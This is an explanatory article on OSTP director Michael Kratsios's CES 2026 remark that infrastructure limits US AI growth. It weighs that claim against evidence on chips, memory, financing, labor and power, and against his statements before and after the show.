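# Michael Kratsios at CES 2026 on infrastructure as the main constraint on US AI growth

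## The speaker, the event and the terms of the debate

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. On 7 January 2026 he appeared at CES, an annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, and said that infrastructure, chiefly energy and data centers, had become the main constraint on the growth of artificial intelligence in the United States. He also set out the Trump administration's strategy for winning what it calls the AI race. If he was right, a company with more chips or more money would gain little until it had a data center with enough electricity to run the chips.

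### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios, who was 39 when he spoke at CES, worked in finance for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump White House in 2017. There he effectively ran OSTP until the president found a permanent head, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Michael Kratsios to lead White House tech office* (2025). Trump nominated him as the government's chief technology officer in March 2019, and from July 2020 he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Between Trump's presidencies he was a managing director of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, a margin the White House publicized in *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025). He still held the post in November 2026, when Donovan disputed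 his views on research funding in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026).

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's previous arrangements for scientific advice. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the director's primary function is to advise on the scientific and technological side of questions that reach "the highest levels of Government." The director also evaluates the federal research effort, helps the budget office review agencies' proposed research spending, and helps the president coordinate the agencies' research programs. The office is small, with an appropriation of $7.96 million for the 2023 fiscal year, according to Blevins (2023) in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service overview.

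Much of an OSTP director's influence comes from a second title, assistant to the president for science and technology. Blevins notes that this position needs no Senate confirmation and may bring extra status and access. Its holder manages the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across agencies, and co-chairs a council of outside advisers. Kratsios has both titles, unlike the OSTP director in Trump's first term. But according to an older Congressional Research Service report, some experts complained that the National Science and Technology Council had too little authority over the agencies it was supposed to coordinate.

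OSTP cannot license a power plant, order a utility to connect a data center or overrule a county zoning board. Kratsios can help write the orders the president signs, press agencies to carry them out and speak publicly for the administration. His remarks at CES are good evidence of what the White House wanted, but other people, many of them outside the federal government, make most of the decisions that would relieve an infrastructure shortage.

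### CES and the association that runs it

CES began as the Consumer Electronics Show, and televisions and household gadgets still fill much of the floor. In recent years, chipmakers and carmakers have used it to announce products, and companies from many industries go there to make deals. The organizer counted more than 148,000 attendees and 4,100 exhibitors at the 2026 show, along with hundreds of government officials.

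The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade body that lobbies in Washington for its more than 1,200 member companies, organizes CES. The CES program entry for Kratsios's session, *America's AI Future*, lists a "fireside chat," an informal interview before an audience, from 11:30 to noon. Kinsey Fabrizio, CTA's president, moderated it.

CTA had supported Kratsios from the start. When he was confirmed, its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, said that CTA had led a coalition in favor of the nomination. Shapiro interviewed him for members on 24 July 2025, one day after the administration published its AI strategy, at an event called *Views from The White House* (2025). A week after the CES session, Kratsios testified about that strategy before a House subcommittee, and CTA submitted a statement, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), calling the strategy "bold, pragmatic, and exactly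 what America needs."

In the statement, CTA praised the administration for supporting the use of publicly available data to train AI, for prioritizing research, and for seeking to end differing state rules. It urged Congress to put a national framework into law but made no request about power plants, power lines or data centers. Many of CTA's members make or sell devices, and fifty sets of state rules may be a more immediate problem for them. The host shared Kratsios's general aims but did not repeat in the statement his view that infrastructure is the main constraint on AI growth.

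Others at the show came closer to it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told Bloomberg that his industry would have had "a very hard time growing at all" without Trump's energy policy. Axios's *Big Tech embraces Trump's AI agenda at CES* quoted the interview as one sign that a usually nonpartisan event had moved toward the administration. Senior officials from the departments of Energy, State and Commerce also spoke there. One veteran attendee told Axios that he had never found CES especially political, and the deals on the floor probably had little to do with Washington. But in his own session, Kratsios took questions from the head of an organization that had campaigned for his appointment and wanted much of what he had come to promote. The audience could learn the administration's position there but was unlikely to see it challenged.

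### From the 2019 order to the AI Action Plan

The policy that Kratsios invoked goes back to an executive order that Trump signed on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more government data and computing resources to researchers, help set technical standards and support training for workers. *Michael J.K. Kratsios*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), credits him as the architect of the initiative and calls it the nation's first AI strategy. Whether it was the first is debatable, since the Obama White House had published a national plan for AI research in October 2016. The 2019 order was broader and came from the president himself.

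The order treated computing as a resource that agencies already owned and could share with scientists. It did not address electricity, and it contained no program for building data centers or power plants. At the time, the largest AI models ran on a small fraction of the hardware that later models would need.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within days signed a new order on AI that revoked Biden administration policies he considered obstacles. According to Government Technology, the White House presented it as a continuation of the 2019 order. The new order also called for an action plan, which the administration released on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Kratsios signed the introduction with David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The AI Action Plan has three parts, called pillars.

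Under the first pillar, innovation, the administration proposed to remove rules that it thought slowed AI companies down, encourage models that anyone can download and modify, and use AI in more of the government's work, including the military's. The White House emphasized deregulation a year later, when its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described the Plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations."

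Infrastructure is the Plan's second pillar, and the CES claim comes from it. The pillar covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity for both. It recommends speeding up permitting, keeping existing power plants open, getting more use out of existing power lines, and adding sources that can run on demand, such as nuclear and geothermal plants. It also covers training the electricians and other skilled workers needed to build this infrastructure.

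The third pillar concerns other countries. The administration wanted American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, so that those countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology. It also wanted tighter controls to keep the most advanced chips from adversaries, and more American influence in the international bodies that set technical standards.

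The Plan, published in July 2025, does not rank its three pillars. It shows that the administration considered infrastructure essential, but not that it considered infrastructure to be in the shortest supply. That stronger claim needs separate evidence.

### Who leads White House AI policy

In January 2026 Kratsios shared responsibility for AI policy with Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor whom Trump had chosen in December 2024 as his "AI and crypto czar," an official who coordinates policy on those subjects across agencies. Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025) reported that the two were expected to work closely on regulation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) later gave Sacks the larger role, naming him and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from the technology industry, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

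That June 2026 report was about their departure. Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and influence was passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Accounts of Sacks's exit differ slightly. When Trump made him co-chair of the council of outside science advisers, a senior adviser insisted to Fox Business that Sacks would remain czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). By October, NPR wrote that he had stepped down as czar earlier in the year (*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). NPR's account is later and fits better with what Axios found in June.

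Jay Clayton, the new czar, took over on 4 October 2026. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been director of national intelligence only since 3 August, according to a release from his own office, ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" drawn from several agencies. Kratsios was not among the members NPR listed.

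The change of personnel moved the focus away from power supply. Two weeks after the appointment, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had called the technology a "national security issue" and that his group was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton still had the AI portfolio on 23 November, when he was about to also become temporary head of the White House cyber office, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

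On 29 September 2026 Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage with "super intelligence," or SI. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and federal agencies now use the new term in their letters, websites and policy documents. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the order sets no such threshold. It applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and it leaves older rules and contracts unchanged. An "SI data center" in a White House text of late 2026 therefore means the same as an "AI data center" in the Action Plan. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to draft a fuller definition for Congress.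 As is typical of OSTP assignments, Kratsios would write the text and Congress would decide whether to adopt it.

### Compute, power and the grid

*Compute* is the computing capacity that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes mostly from specialized chips, which developers install by the hundred thousand. Because every chip draws electricity, the industry now describes its largest projects by power demand instead of chip count.

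A *data center* is a building or group of buildings that houses those chips and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. AI chips sit close together and run hot, so an AI data center needs far more electricity and cooling per square foot than an ordinary one. The largest projects need a gigawatt (GW) or more. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

*Power* is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, and *energy* is the amount it uses over a period. The two are easy to convert. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses

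1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours.

At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours per home, that much electricity would supply more than 800,000 American households. A site that averaged 80 percent of its maximum would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year, but its power supply would still have to be able to deliver the full gigawatt whenever needed. For the same reason, a region can produce enough energy over a year and still run short of power on a hot August afternoon, when air conditioners and data centers run at the same time.

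A *grid operator* constantly balances supply and demand on a regional network, because the grid itself stores almost no electricity. PJM does this for all or part of thirteen mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. Neither owns the power plants or lines it directs. In much of the Southeast and the West, utilities do the balancing themselves.

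*Interconnection* is the process of joining a power plant or a large user to the grid. Engineers first model how the new connection would affect nearby lines and transformers. The parties then agree on which upgrades are necessary and who will pay for them before construction begins. Since both plants and data centers must go through this process, a finished plant can sit idle because it isn't connected while a finished data center a few counties away waits for power.

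## What Kratsios said at CES

Kratsios and Fabrizio (some reports spell her first name "Kinzie") spoke for half an hour in a ballroom at the Fontainebleau hotel in Las Vegas, according to his CES speaker page, *Michael Kratsios*. Their talk was part of CES Foundry, a new section of the show for AI and quantum technology. In its own recap, CES called the conversation a highlight of Foundry's opening day.

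Three short news reports are the main evidence of what Kratsios said, because no transcript or recording of the session has surfaced, including on the CES program page. MeriTalk, which covers technology in government, published the fullest account and nearly all the direct quotations. The other two reports are *CES2026* (2026) from Broadband Breakfast, a news service on internet policy, and *U.S. Government Takes Center Stage at CES 2026* (2026) from Washington AI Network, a group that holds events for people in AI policy. A recording may exist, because the organizer posted video pages for other policy sessions, such as CES's *Technology, Security & U.S. Power* (2026), a conversation with an under secretary of state.

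### The wording of the main claim

Only Broadband Breakfast reported that Kratsios ranked infrastructure as the top constraint. A summary line under its headline attributes to him the view that infrastructure "is now the primary constraint on AI growth." The line paraphrases Kratsios without quoting him, so "primary" may be the journalist's word.

MeriTalk reported no such ranking. Its article opened with a coming AI bill and reached energy only toward the end. Washington AI Network came closer, calling infrastructure "a central theme" of his remarks and describing an urgent need for data centers, energy systems and faster permitting. But parts of its account closely resemble Broadband Breakfast's. Both sum up the strategy as innovation, infrastructure and "global deployment," and both then discuss rules that slow commercialization and the costs of state laws for startups. The two reports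 may not be independent, since one writer may have worked from the other's article, or both from the same notes.

Kratsios very probably described infrastructure as a serious limit on AI growth. A news service that specializes in infrastructure is unlikely to have invented the point, though it is also the kind of outlet most likely to lead with it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he meant that infrastructure was the main limit or one of several.

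The three priorities are better supported. They match the pillars of the AI Action Plan, with "global deployment" in place of international partnerships. Under innovation, Kratsios wanted to sustain American research and remove rules that keep products off the market. "Sometimes you have to take rules down," he said, according to MeriTalk, but sometimes the government has to write new ones so that a technology can spread. The reports include little about the third priority, global deployment, beyond the aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI.

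### Power, nuclear energy and local opposition

Kratsios told the audience that a company that wants a data center should build its own power supply rather than draw on the wider grid and raise prices for other Americans. He said the administration was pressing the big data center companies on this and would keep doing so for a very long time.

MeriTalk quotes Kratsios as saying that "the press" had made this position clear, but he almost certainly said "the president." *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a hearing on 10 September 2025, shows him telling senators that Trump himself had spoken of the value of "behind the meter" power, meaning generation on the customer's side of the utility's meter. In Bloomberg's *Trump Adviser*, an interview at Davos later in January, Kratsios again cited the president, this time for a social media post telling data center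 companies to keep consumers' energy prices from rising. When Dille, an editor at MeriTalk, reprinted the CES quotation in February, she left out its opening words.

Kratsios was urging companies to supply their own power. MeriTalk noted that the administration had issued no public policy or statement requiring them to do so, and that Trump had only suggested faster approvals for AI companies that build plants attached to their data centers. OpenAI and Oracle were already building an off-grid gas plant in Texas, and xAI had run gas turbines for its data centers in Tennessee.

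In his State of the Union address that February, Trump announced a similar "ratepayer protection pledge," which Dille said Kratsios had previewed at CES. By late March, Kratsios was describing a looser commitment. He said in Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026) that the companies had agreed to "build, bring or buy their own power." Companies can buy power over the grid, which he had seemed to discourage at CES.

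Kratsios said he wanted companies to build their own power because of the price other customers pay, which is a separate issue from whether AI companies can get enough electricity. Household bills might rise to pay for new lines even where there is plenty of spare generation, and a region with a severe shortage might protect households by making data centers wait. His remark fits the view that power is scarce, but it would also make sense if power were plentiful.

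Kratsios also named nuclear energy as one of the administration's three technology priorities, along with AI and quantum technology. MeriTalk paraphrased this remark and linked it to the strain that data centers put on existing energy supplies. A week later, in written testimony to a House subcommittee, Kratsios said the Energy Department was making room for experiments, helping companies build small modular reactors, and pursuing fusion. Most of this work could add little electricity soon, so it is better suited to a shortage in later years than to one in January 2026.

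Kratsios's most specific remark about infrastructure concerned local government. According to MeriTalk, the administration had removed what it considered regulatory roadblocks to energy projects, but Kratsios said the biggest challenge was "at the local level." The phrase "biggest challenge" is the reporter's. He proposed making sure that communities benefit from having a data center nearby.

This was a shift from September, when Senator Tammy Baldwin asked what he would say to people in Wisconsin who worried about the millions of gallons of water that data centers use each day. He pointed to statements by the president and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency about clean air and water. At CES, he accepted that residents would want something in return. The admission is also awkward for the White House because, if the hardest obstacle is local, presidential orders about federal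 permits leave most of it in place.

### State laws, self-driving cars and schools

According to MeriTalk's report, much of the session was about subjects other than power. Kratsios said that he and Sacks were preparing a national legislative framework for AI, which the administration would send to Congress in 2026. He hoped it would be "pro-innovation" and also protect children. The White House released its proposal that spring, and Kratsios told Axios in March that the effort was in its "early innings."

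The framework was meant to end the differences among state AI laws. By MeriTalk's count, 38 states had passed more than 100 such laws in 2025. Congress had declined to override them, and in December Trump signed an executive order against them. The administration was still asking Congress for a law to block state AI legislation, so MeriTalk overstated the order's effect when it wrote that the order had done so.

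Broadband Breakfast paraphrased Kratsios as arguing that differing laws hurt startups and small businesses most because they have no in-house lawyers to track them. He has made this argument more consistently than any claim about infrastructure. He told senators in September that a patchwork of laws favored large companies with "armies of lawyers," and repeated the point in May. Fabrizio and Shapiro had opened the show with a keynote that touched on governments impeding AI, according to *CES 2026* (2026) in TWICE, a consumer electronics trade publication.

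Kratsios blamed slow government for holding back self-driving cars. He said he and Fabrizio could build "an amazing self-driving vehicle in our garage" but could not sell it until the government approved it. The administration wanted new rules within two years. His example overstates the federal role a little. American carmakers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the safety standards, and they need an exemption only when a design departs from those standards, as a car without a steering wheel might, though many self-driving companies want to sell such designs.

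On 11 March the transportation secretary announced next steps on automated vehicles with Kratsios present, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Hosts First-Ever National AV Safety Forum* (2026). But by June a federal framework for such vehicles still existed only in proposed bills, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Covington also noted that manufacturers had long considered the exemption process a roadblock.

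In this example, Kratsios named regulation as the obstacle, and more electricity would not help a self-driving car that cannot legally be sold. If he did call infrastructure the primary constraint, he was probably talking about the computing that large AI models need, not about every product that uses AI.

Kratsios also said that AI literacy should start in K-12 schools and continue through retraining programs that lead adults to AI-related jobs, though only Washington AI Network reported these remarks. In testimony to Congress the following week, he said that more than 250 companies had signed a pledge to invest in AI education. Scientific American reported from the hearing that he also said about 35,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force, a program to bring technology specialists into government.

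### What he said before and after

Kratsios has not consistently ranked infrastructure first. He came closest on 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared, when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He called the ability to produce enough electricity and build data centers "the key ingredient" of the AI revolution, according to the CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

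He also addressed whether chips, rather than infrastructure, were the main constraint, a point missing from the CES reports. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that they might be, because Nvidia and its chip manufacturer, TSMC, could make only so many a month. Kratsios disagreed. He said the largest American cloud companies had told him that they had the chips they needed, and that there were "more than enough" for the next couple of years. Allen then suggested that electricians and permitting were the bottlenecks on Kratsios's mind, and Kratsios said yes.

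The mention of electricians referred to a story Kratsios had just told. The head of a company building the first large Stargate data center, an OpenAI project in Texas, had said that his biggest challenge was finding enough electricians and that he was flying them in from more than 40 states. Kratsios thus presented skilled workers and permits as scarce in July, but in January he stressed local consent and companies' own power plants. "Infrastructure" is broad enough to cover all of these, so he could change his mind about the actual bottleneck without appearing to.

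Allen also asked how the government would know whether it was moving fast enough. Kratsios said he would probably track the time from a developer's first application to approval and the start of construction. That would measure permitting speed but not later delays, such as a data center waiting years for a grid connection.

Kratsios told a Senate committee in September that it was "vital" that permitting reform remain a priority, and that AI also requires concrete, steel and critical minerals. But he gave his strongest endorsement to the program to sell American AI packages abroad, which he called "probably one of the most important actions" in the Plan. He did not describe power or data centers in similar terms, even when senators brought them up.

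Two of those exchanges concern whether the administration acted as though electricity were scarce. Senator Bernie Moreno said that wind and solar had made up 94 percent of new generation over the previous four years and could not power an AI boom, and Kratsios agreed. Senator Edward Markey cited an analysis predicting that data centers would raise electricity bills by as much as 25 percent over the next four years. He accused the administration of making the problem worse by stopping wind and solar projects, including an offshore wind farm that was 80 percent complete. Kratsios did not know the analysis. He replied that no administration had been more committed to expanding generation and lowering energy costs, but he did not address the canceled projects. Even if Moreno was right that wind and solar alone cannot supply enough power for AI, stopping a nearly finished wind farm is hard to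 reconcile with the view that a shortage of electricity is holding AI back.

On 14 January 2026, a week after CES, Kratsios told the House subcommittee that the administration's efforts to cut red tape and help AI construction had been "enormously successful." He mentioned CES only to describe the excitement there about AI and quantum science, and he didn't call infrastructure a constraint. His statements at the two events are consistent if he meant that the federal government had done its part and the remaining obstacles were in counties and towns, as MeriTalk's account suggests. Subcommittee members themselves raised the local effects of data centers, according to Scientific American.

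The Davos interview is harder to reconcile with the CES claim. Kratsios called energy "a key driver" of the AI race and said how hard it was to get permits was on everyone's mind. But when Bloomberg asked whether constraints were coming, he said the industry was "finding a way to push through it." He was then pressed on China's larger energy supply, and said the United States had so far been able to meet its own demand and that "we're in a good place." If supply was keeping up with demand, electricity was not the main constraint that month.

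The contradiction may be less sharp than it appears. The question about China concerned the nation's total capacity, and a country can have enough power plants overall while individual projects wait for a connection. Kratsios was also addressing investors and foreign officials, and a White House adviser would be unlikely to announce a shortage to them. But his CES audience gave him a motive to emphasize an infrastructure shortage, since it supported his case for faster approvals. He gave no figures with either remark.

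In the same interview he said adoption was "the biggest thing" in winning the AI race, because a model at the top of the rankings doesn't matter if nobody uses it. This doesn't by itself conflict with the CES claim, since infrastructure can be the main obstacle to adoption.

By spring he was talking about infrastructure mostly in terms of household bills. When Axios pressed him in March on voters' fears about jobs, child safety and technology in daily life, he kept returning to the ratepayer pledge. At a Milken Institute event in May, transcribed as *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, he again listed infrastructure as the second of three pillars and cited the pledge. When the interviewer, Julia Boorstin of CNBC, asked what concerns he was hearing from technology companies, he named adoption rather than power, permits or local opposition. He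 said that winning the AI race meant "adoption, adoption, adoption," and that his conversations with the companies were always about how to speed it up responsibly.

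## What it means to call infrastructure the main constraint

An input is the main constraint on output if increasing it alone would raise output now, while increasing any other single input would not. Electricity can be expensive, slow to arrive and unpopular with a site's neighbors without being the main constraint, because some other input may run out first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm owns AI chips that would draw 1.5 GW if they all ran, counting their cooling. It has finished buildings with live power for only 1.0 GW. The smaller figure sets how much the firm can run:

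running capacity = min(chips, powered buildings) = min(1.5, 1.0) = 1.0 GW.

Another 0.5 GW of chips would raise the firm's chip supply to 2.0 GW but leave running capacity at 1.0 GW, so the new chips would sit in a warehouse with the existing surplus. Another 0.5 GW of powered buildings would raise running capacity from 1.0 to 1.5 GW. After that, more buildings alone would add nothing, because the firm would have no chips to put in them.

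The main constraint can differ by firm and by region. One firm may lack data center space while a competitor has space but lacks chips. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that the gap between power supply and demand in 2030 will vary widely by state, and that several mid-Atlantic, Gulf and Midwestern states have already used up nearly all their spare generating capacity. A claim about the whole country, like the one Kratsios made, can therefore describe at best the most common case or the largest one.

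"AI growth" is equally vague, since it can mean more capable models, more computing capacity or more use of AI by people and businesses. Of these, a shortage of data centers with power most directly limits computing capacity. Its effect on model capability and AI use depends on how developers divide up their capacity and whether customers know what to do with AI once they can get it.

### The three premises

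The claim that Broadband Breakfast attributed to Kratsios rests on three premises: AI growth requires more compute, more compute requires more buildings with power, and those buildings are scarcer, relative to need, than chips, memory, money, skilled people or customers.

The first premise has good support. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2025 that capabilities "continue to grow predictably" as developers train models with more compute and energy. It expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers' frontier work. Those developers could therefore train larger models for a while even if total capacity stopped growing, by outbidding other users for existing chips.

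The second premise is close to a physical fact, since chips can't compute without power. It still allows for better chips that do more with the same power.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which some prominent statements of the claim assume. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, but offers this as its "basic premise." A Stanford course page, by contrast, argues that compute can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing part. It puts growth at 45 percent a year for chip production and 15 percent for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the binding constraint.

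Growth rates alone don't show which input is the constraint, because that also depends on how much of each input there is. If the invented firm had 3 GW of powered buildings for its 1.5 GW of chips, its chips could grow by 45 percent a year and its power by 15 percent for about three years before power ran short.

### Idle chips and empty halls

A better test is to look for what is idle. Chips kept in storage because there is nowhere to run them suggest a shortage of powered buildings, while powered halls with no chips in them suggest a shortage of chips. If both are fully in use and customers are still waiting, the two are roughly in balance and the firm needs more of each. If both are idle, the firm lacks customers or the staff to get the machines running.

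The clearest evidence for the infrastructure claim comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In October 2025, he said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," TechRadar reported. He said his problem was "not a supply issue of chips" but a lack of "warm shells," the industry's term for finished buildings with power and cooling, ready for computers.

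Nadella did not say how many chips were idle or for how long, which matters because new chips always spend some time in storage. A shortage of electricians, transformers or grid connections can also delay a warm shell (a building with power and cooling ready for chips), even where there is plenty of electricity. His remark is therefore better evidence that infrastructure in general is the constraint than that energy is.

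Most other company statements do not separate the possible causes of a computing shortage. Around the time of CES, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company was "compute constrained," which would be true whether it lacked chips, buildings or the money for either. The investor Tunguz collected several similar remarks. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "out of GPUs," the type of chip most AI runs on. A year later Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent, said capacity kept him up at night, and listed power, land and supply chains together.

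By the summer of 2026, it was harder to tell whether Microsoft was short of chips or of places to run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported that the company was giving chips to its own Copilot assistant before customers of Azure, its cloud business. This rationing could mean a shortage of chips, the reverse of Nadella's complaint nine months earlier, but a shortage of warm shells would also leave Microsoft with too few working chips and would look the same from outside.

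Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been more consistent. When he credited Trump's energy policy at CES, he added that "in order for a new industry to emerge, you need energy," as Axios reported. In September 2026 he told a Goldman Sachs conference that Nvidia was tracking "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world," according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. Nvidia probably tracks building sites this closely because it thinks a shortage of them could limit its sales.

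Huang also stands to gain from the argument, because he sells chips and benefits when governments help his customers find power. Customers who are short of power also have a strong reason to buy the newest chips, which do more work per watt. Altman told Congress that "the abundance of energy" would limit the abundance of AI. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) quotes this remark alongside similar ones from Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Altman has a financial interest in the argument too, since he has invested in nuclear power companies.

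Nadella's admission is more credible because owning expensive equipment you can't use is embarrassing. But he made it while denying that the industry had a "compute glut," and investors would much rather hear that a company is short of power than customers.

### Chips and memory

Kratsios said in July 2025 that the big cloud companies had all the chips they needed for the next couple of years. Evidence from chip manufacturing counts against this claim. An AI chip combines three main components: a logic die that does the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. A handful of manufacturers make each component. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American chip designers.

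Packaging was the component in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when those four firms took nearly all the packaging output of TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese manufacturer. After TSMC expanded, memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four firms were using almost the entire world supply of high-bandwidth memory. In May 2026 all three major producers were effectively sold out, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker.

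As prices rose, the four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about two-thirds of the increase. Logic was easier to get than memory because AI chips used only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic production, so their designers could outbid phone and computer makers for more. Epoch expects that to change as the next generation of AI chips moves to newer factories.

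The advisory newsletter techsoda reached a similar conclusion in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* in July 2026. It argued that more packaging capacity had not shortened the wait for AI chips, as it should have, because memory had become the limit.

A chip factory can be sold out even if chips are not the main constraint, because buyers who expect a shortage order early, and some of their chips may then wait for a building, as Microsoft's did. Both shortages can also exist at once if chips go to firms that have no room for them while firms with room are still in line. But a company with a large and growing stock of idle chips would eventually cut its orders, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. McKinsey also noted that developers' requests for grid connections often outpace the supply of chips to fill the buildings.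 So in 2026 chips were a serious candidate for the main constraint, and for some firms they were probably a tighter limit than infrastructure.

### Money

AI data centers cost so much that a lack of money could stop them before any physical shortage does. Anthropic is a good test case because it announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion in debt that lenders then committed to the buildout.

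The debt came in two parts. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and the systems around them, which Anthropic leases for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity. In both cases, a separate company borrows the money and owns the equipment or buildings, and Anthropic's payments ultimately repay the lenders.

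Larger companies back most of this. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the rent on the buildings. Investors charged 8.5 percent interest on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't guarantee, and 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt, which also gets repaid first. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and noted that a site with power, permits and finished grid work was worth far more than empty land.

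The case is persuasive for a company with rich suppliers who want it to grow, but a smaller company may not find a guarantor. The Information interviewed executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda and reported that capital, not compute, was emerging as the primary bottleneck. It cited Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. These companies raise large sums to buy the AI chips they rent out, so they know the problem well, but they also benefit if lenders see capital as the only limit on their growth.

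Even the largest companies had less spare cash by late 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). After that, the group would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders after their October results.

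Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, even as Azure's revenue grew 48 percent. Microsoft was probably not short of money, since its sales were growing and it spent less than it had planned. It may have been unable to get equipment or buildings in time, although a few late deliveries or leases could move billions of dollars from one quarter to the next.

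The same figures show why a power shortage is hard to detect from prices. Anthropic's chips cost about $34 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $7 billion for each year of the lease. Electricity to run a gigawatt all year would cost about $0.7 billion at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add only about a tenth of the chips' annual cost. Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that supply will probably keep up, because operators that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Three weeks before Kratsios spoke, others at Epoch had also argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

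Paying more doesn't always get a company power sooner, though. If a connection takes three years, a company willing to pay ten times the usual price for electricity may still have to wait. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile, because power can be the main constraint on what a company runs this year without being a lasting limit on AI. High profits give everyone a reason to find a way around it.

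### Skilled people and customers

A shortage of skilled labor is partly an infrastructure constraint. One Stargate builder flew in electricians from more than 40 states to build a data center, and a shortage of such workers is one reason powered buildings are scarce. Labor would be a separate constraint if companies had the computers but lacked the people to use them. McKinsey found signs of this among AI customers. Many cited a lack of talent and their own company culture as barriers to adoption, and 71 percent of organizations reported negative outcomes when they put AI into use.

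Those difficulties limit how widely businesses use AI, but they had not left data centers idle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping pace with demand, and paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. According to Axios, such shortages are hard to avoid because AI companies have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They lose money if they buy too much and lose customers if they buy too little.

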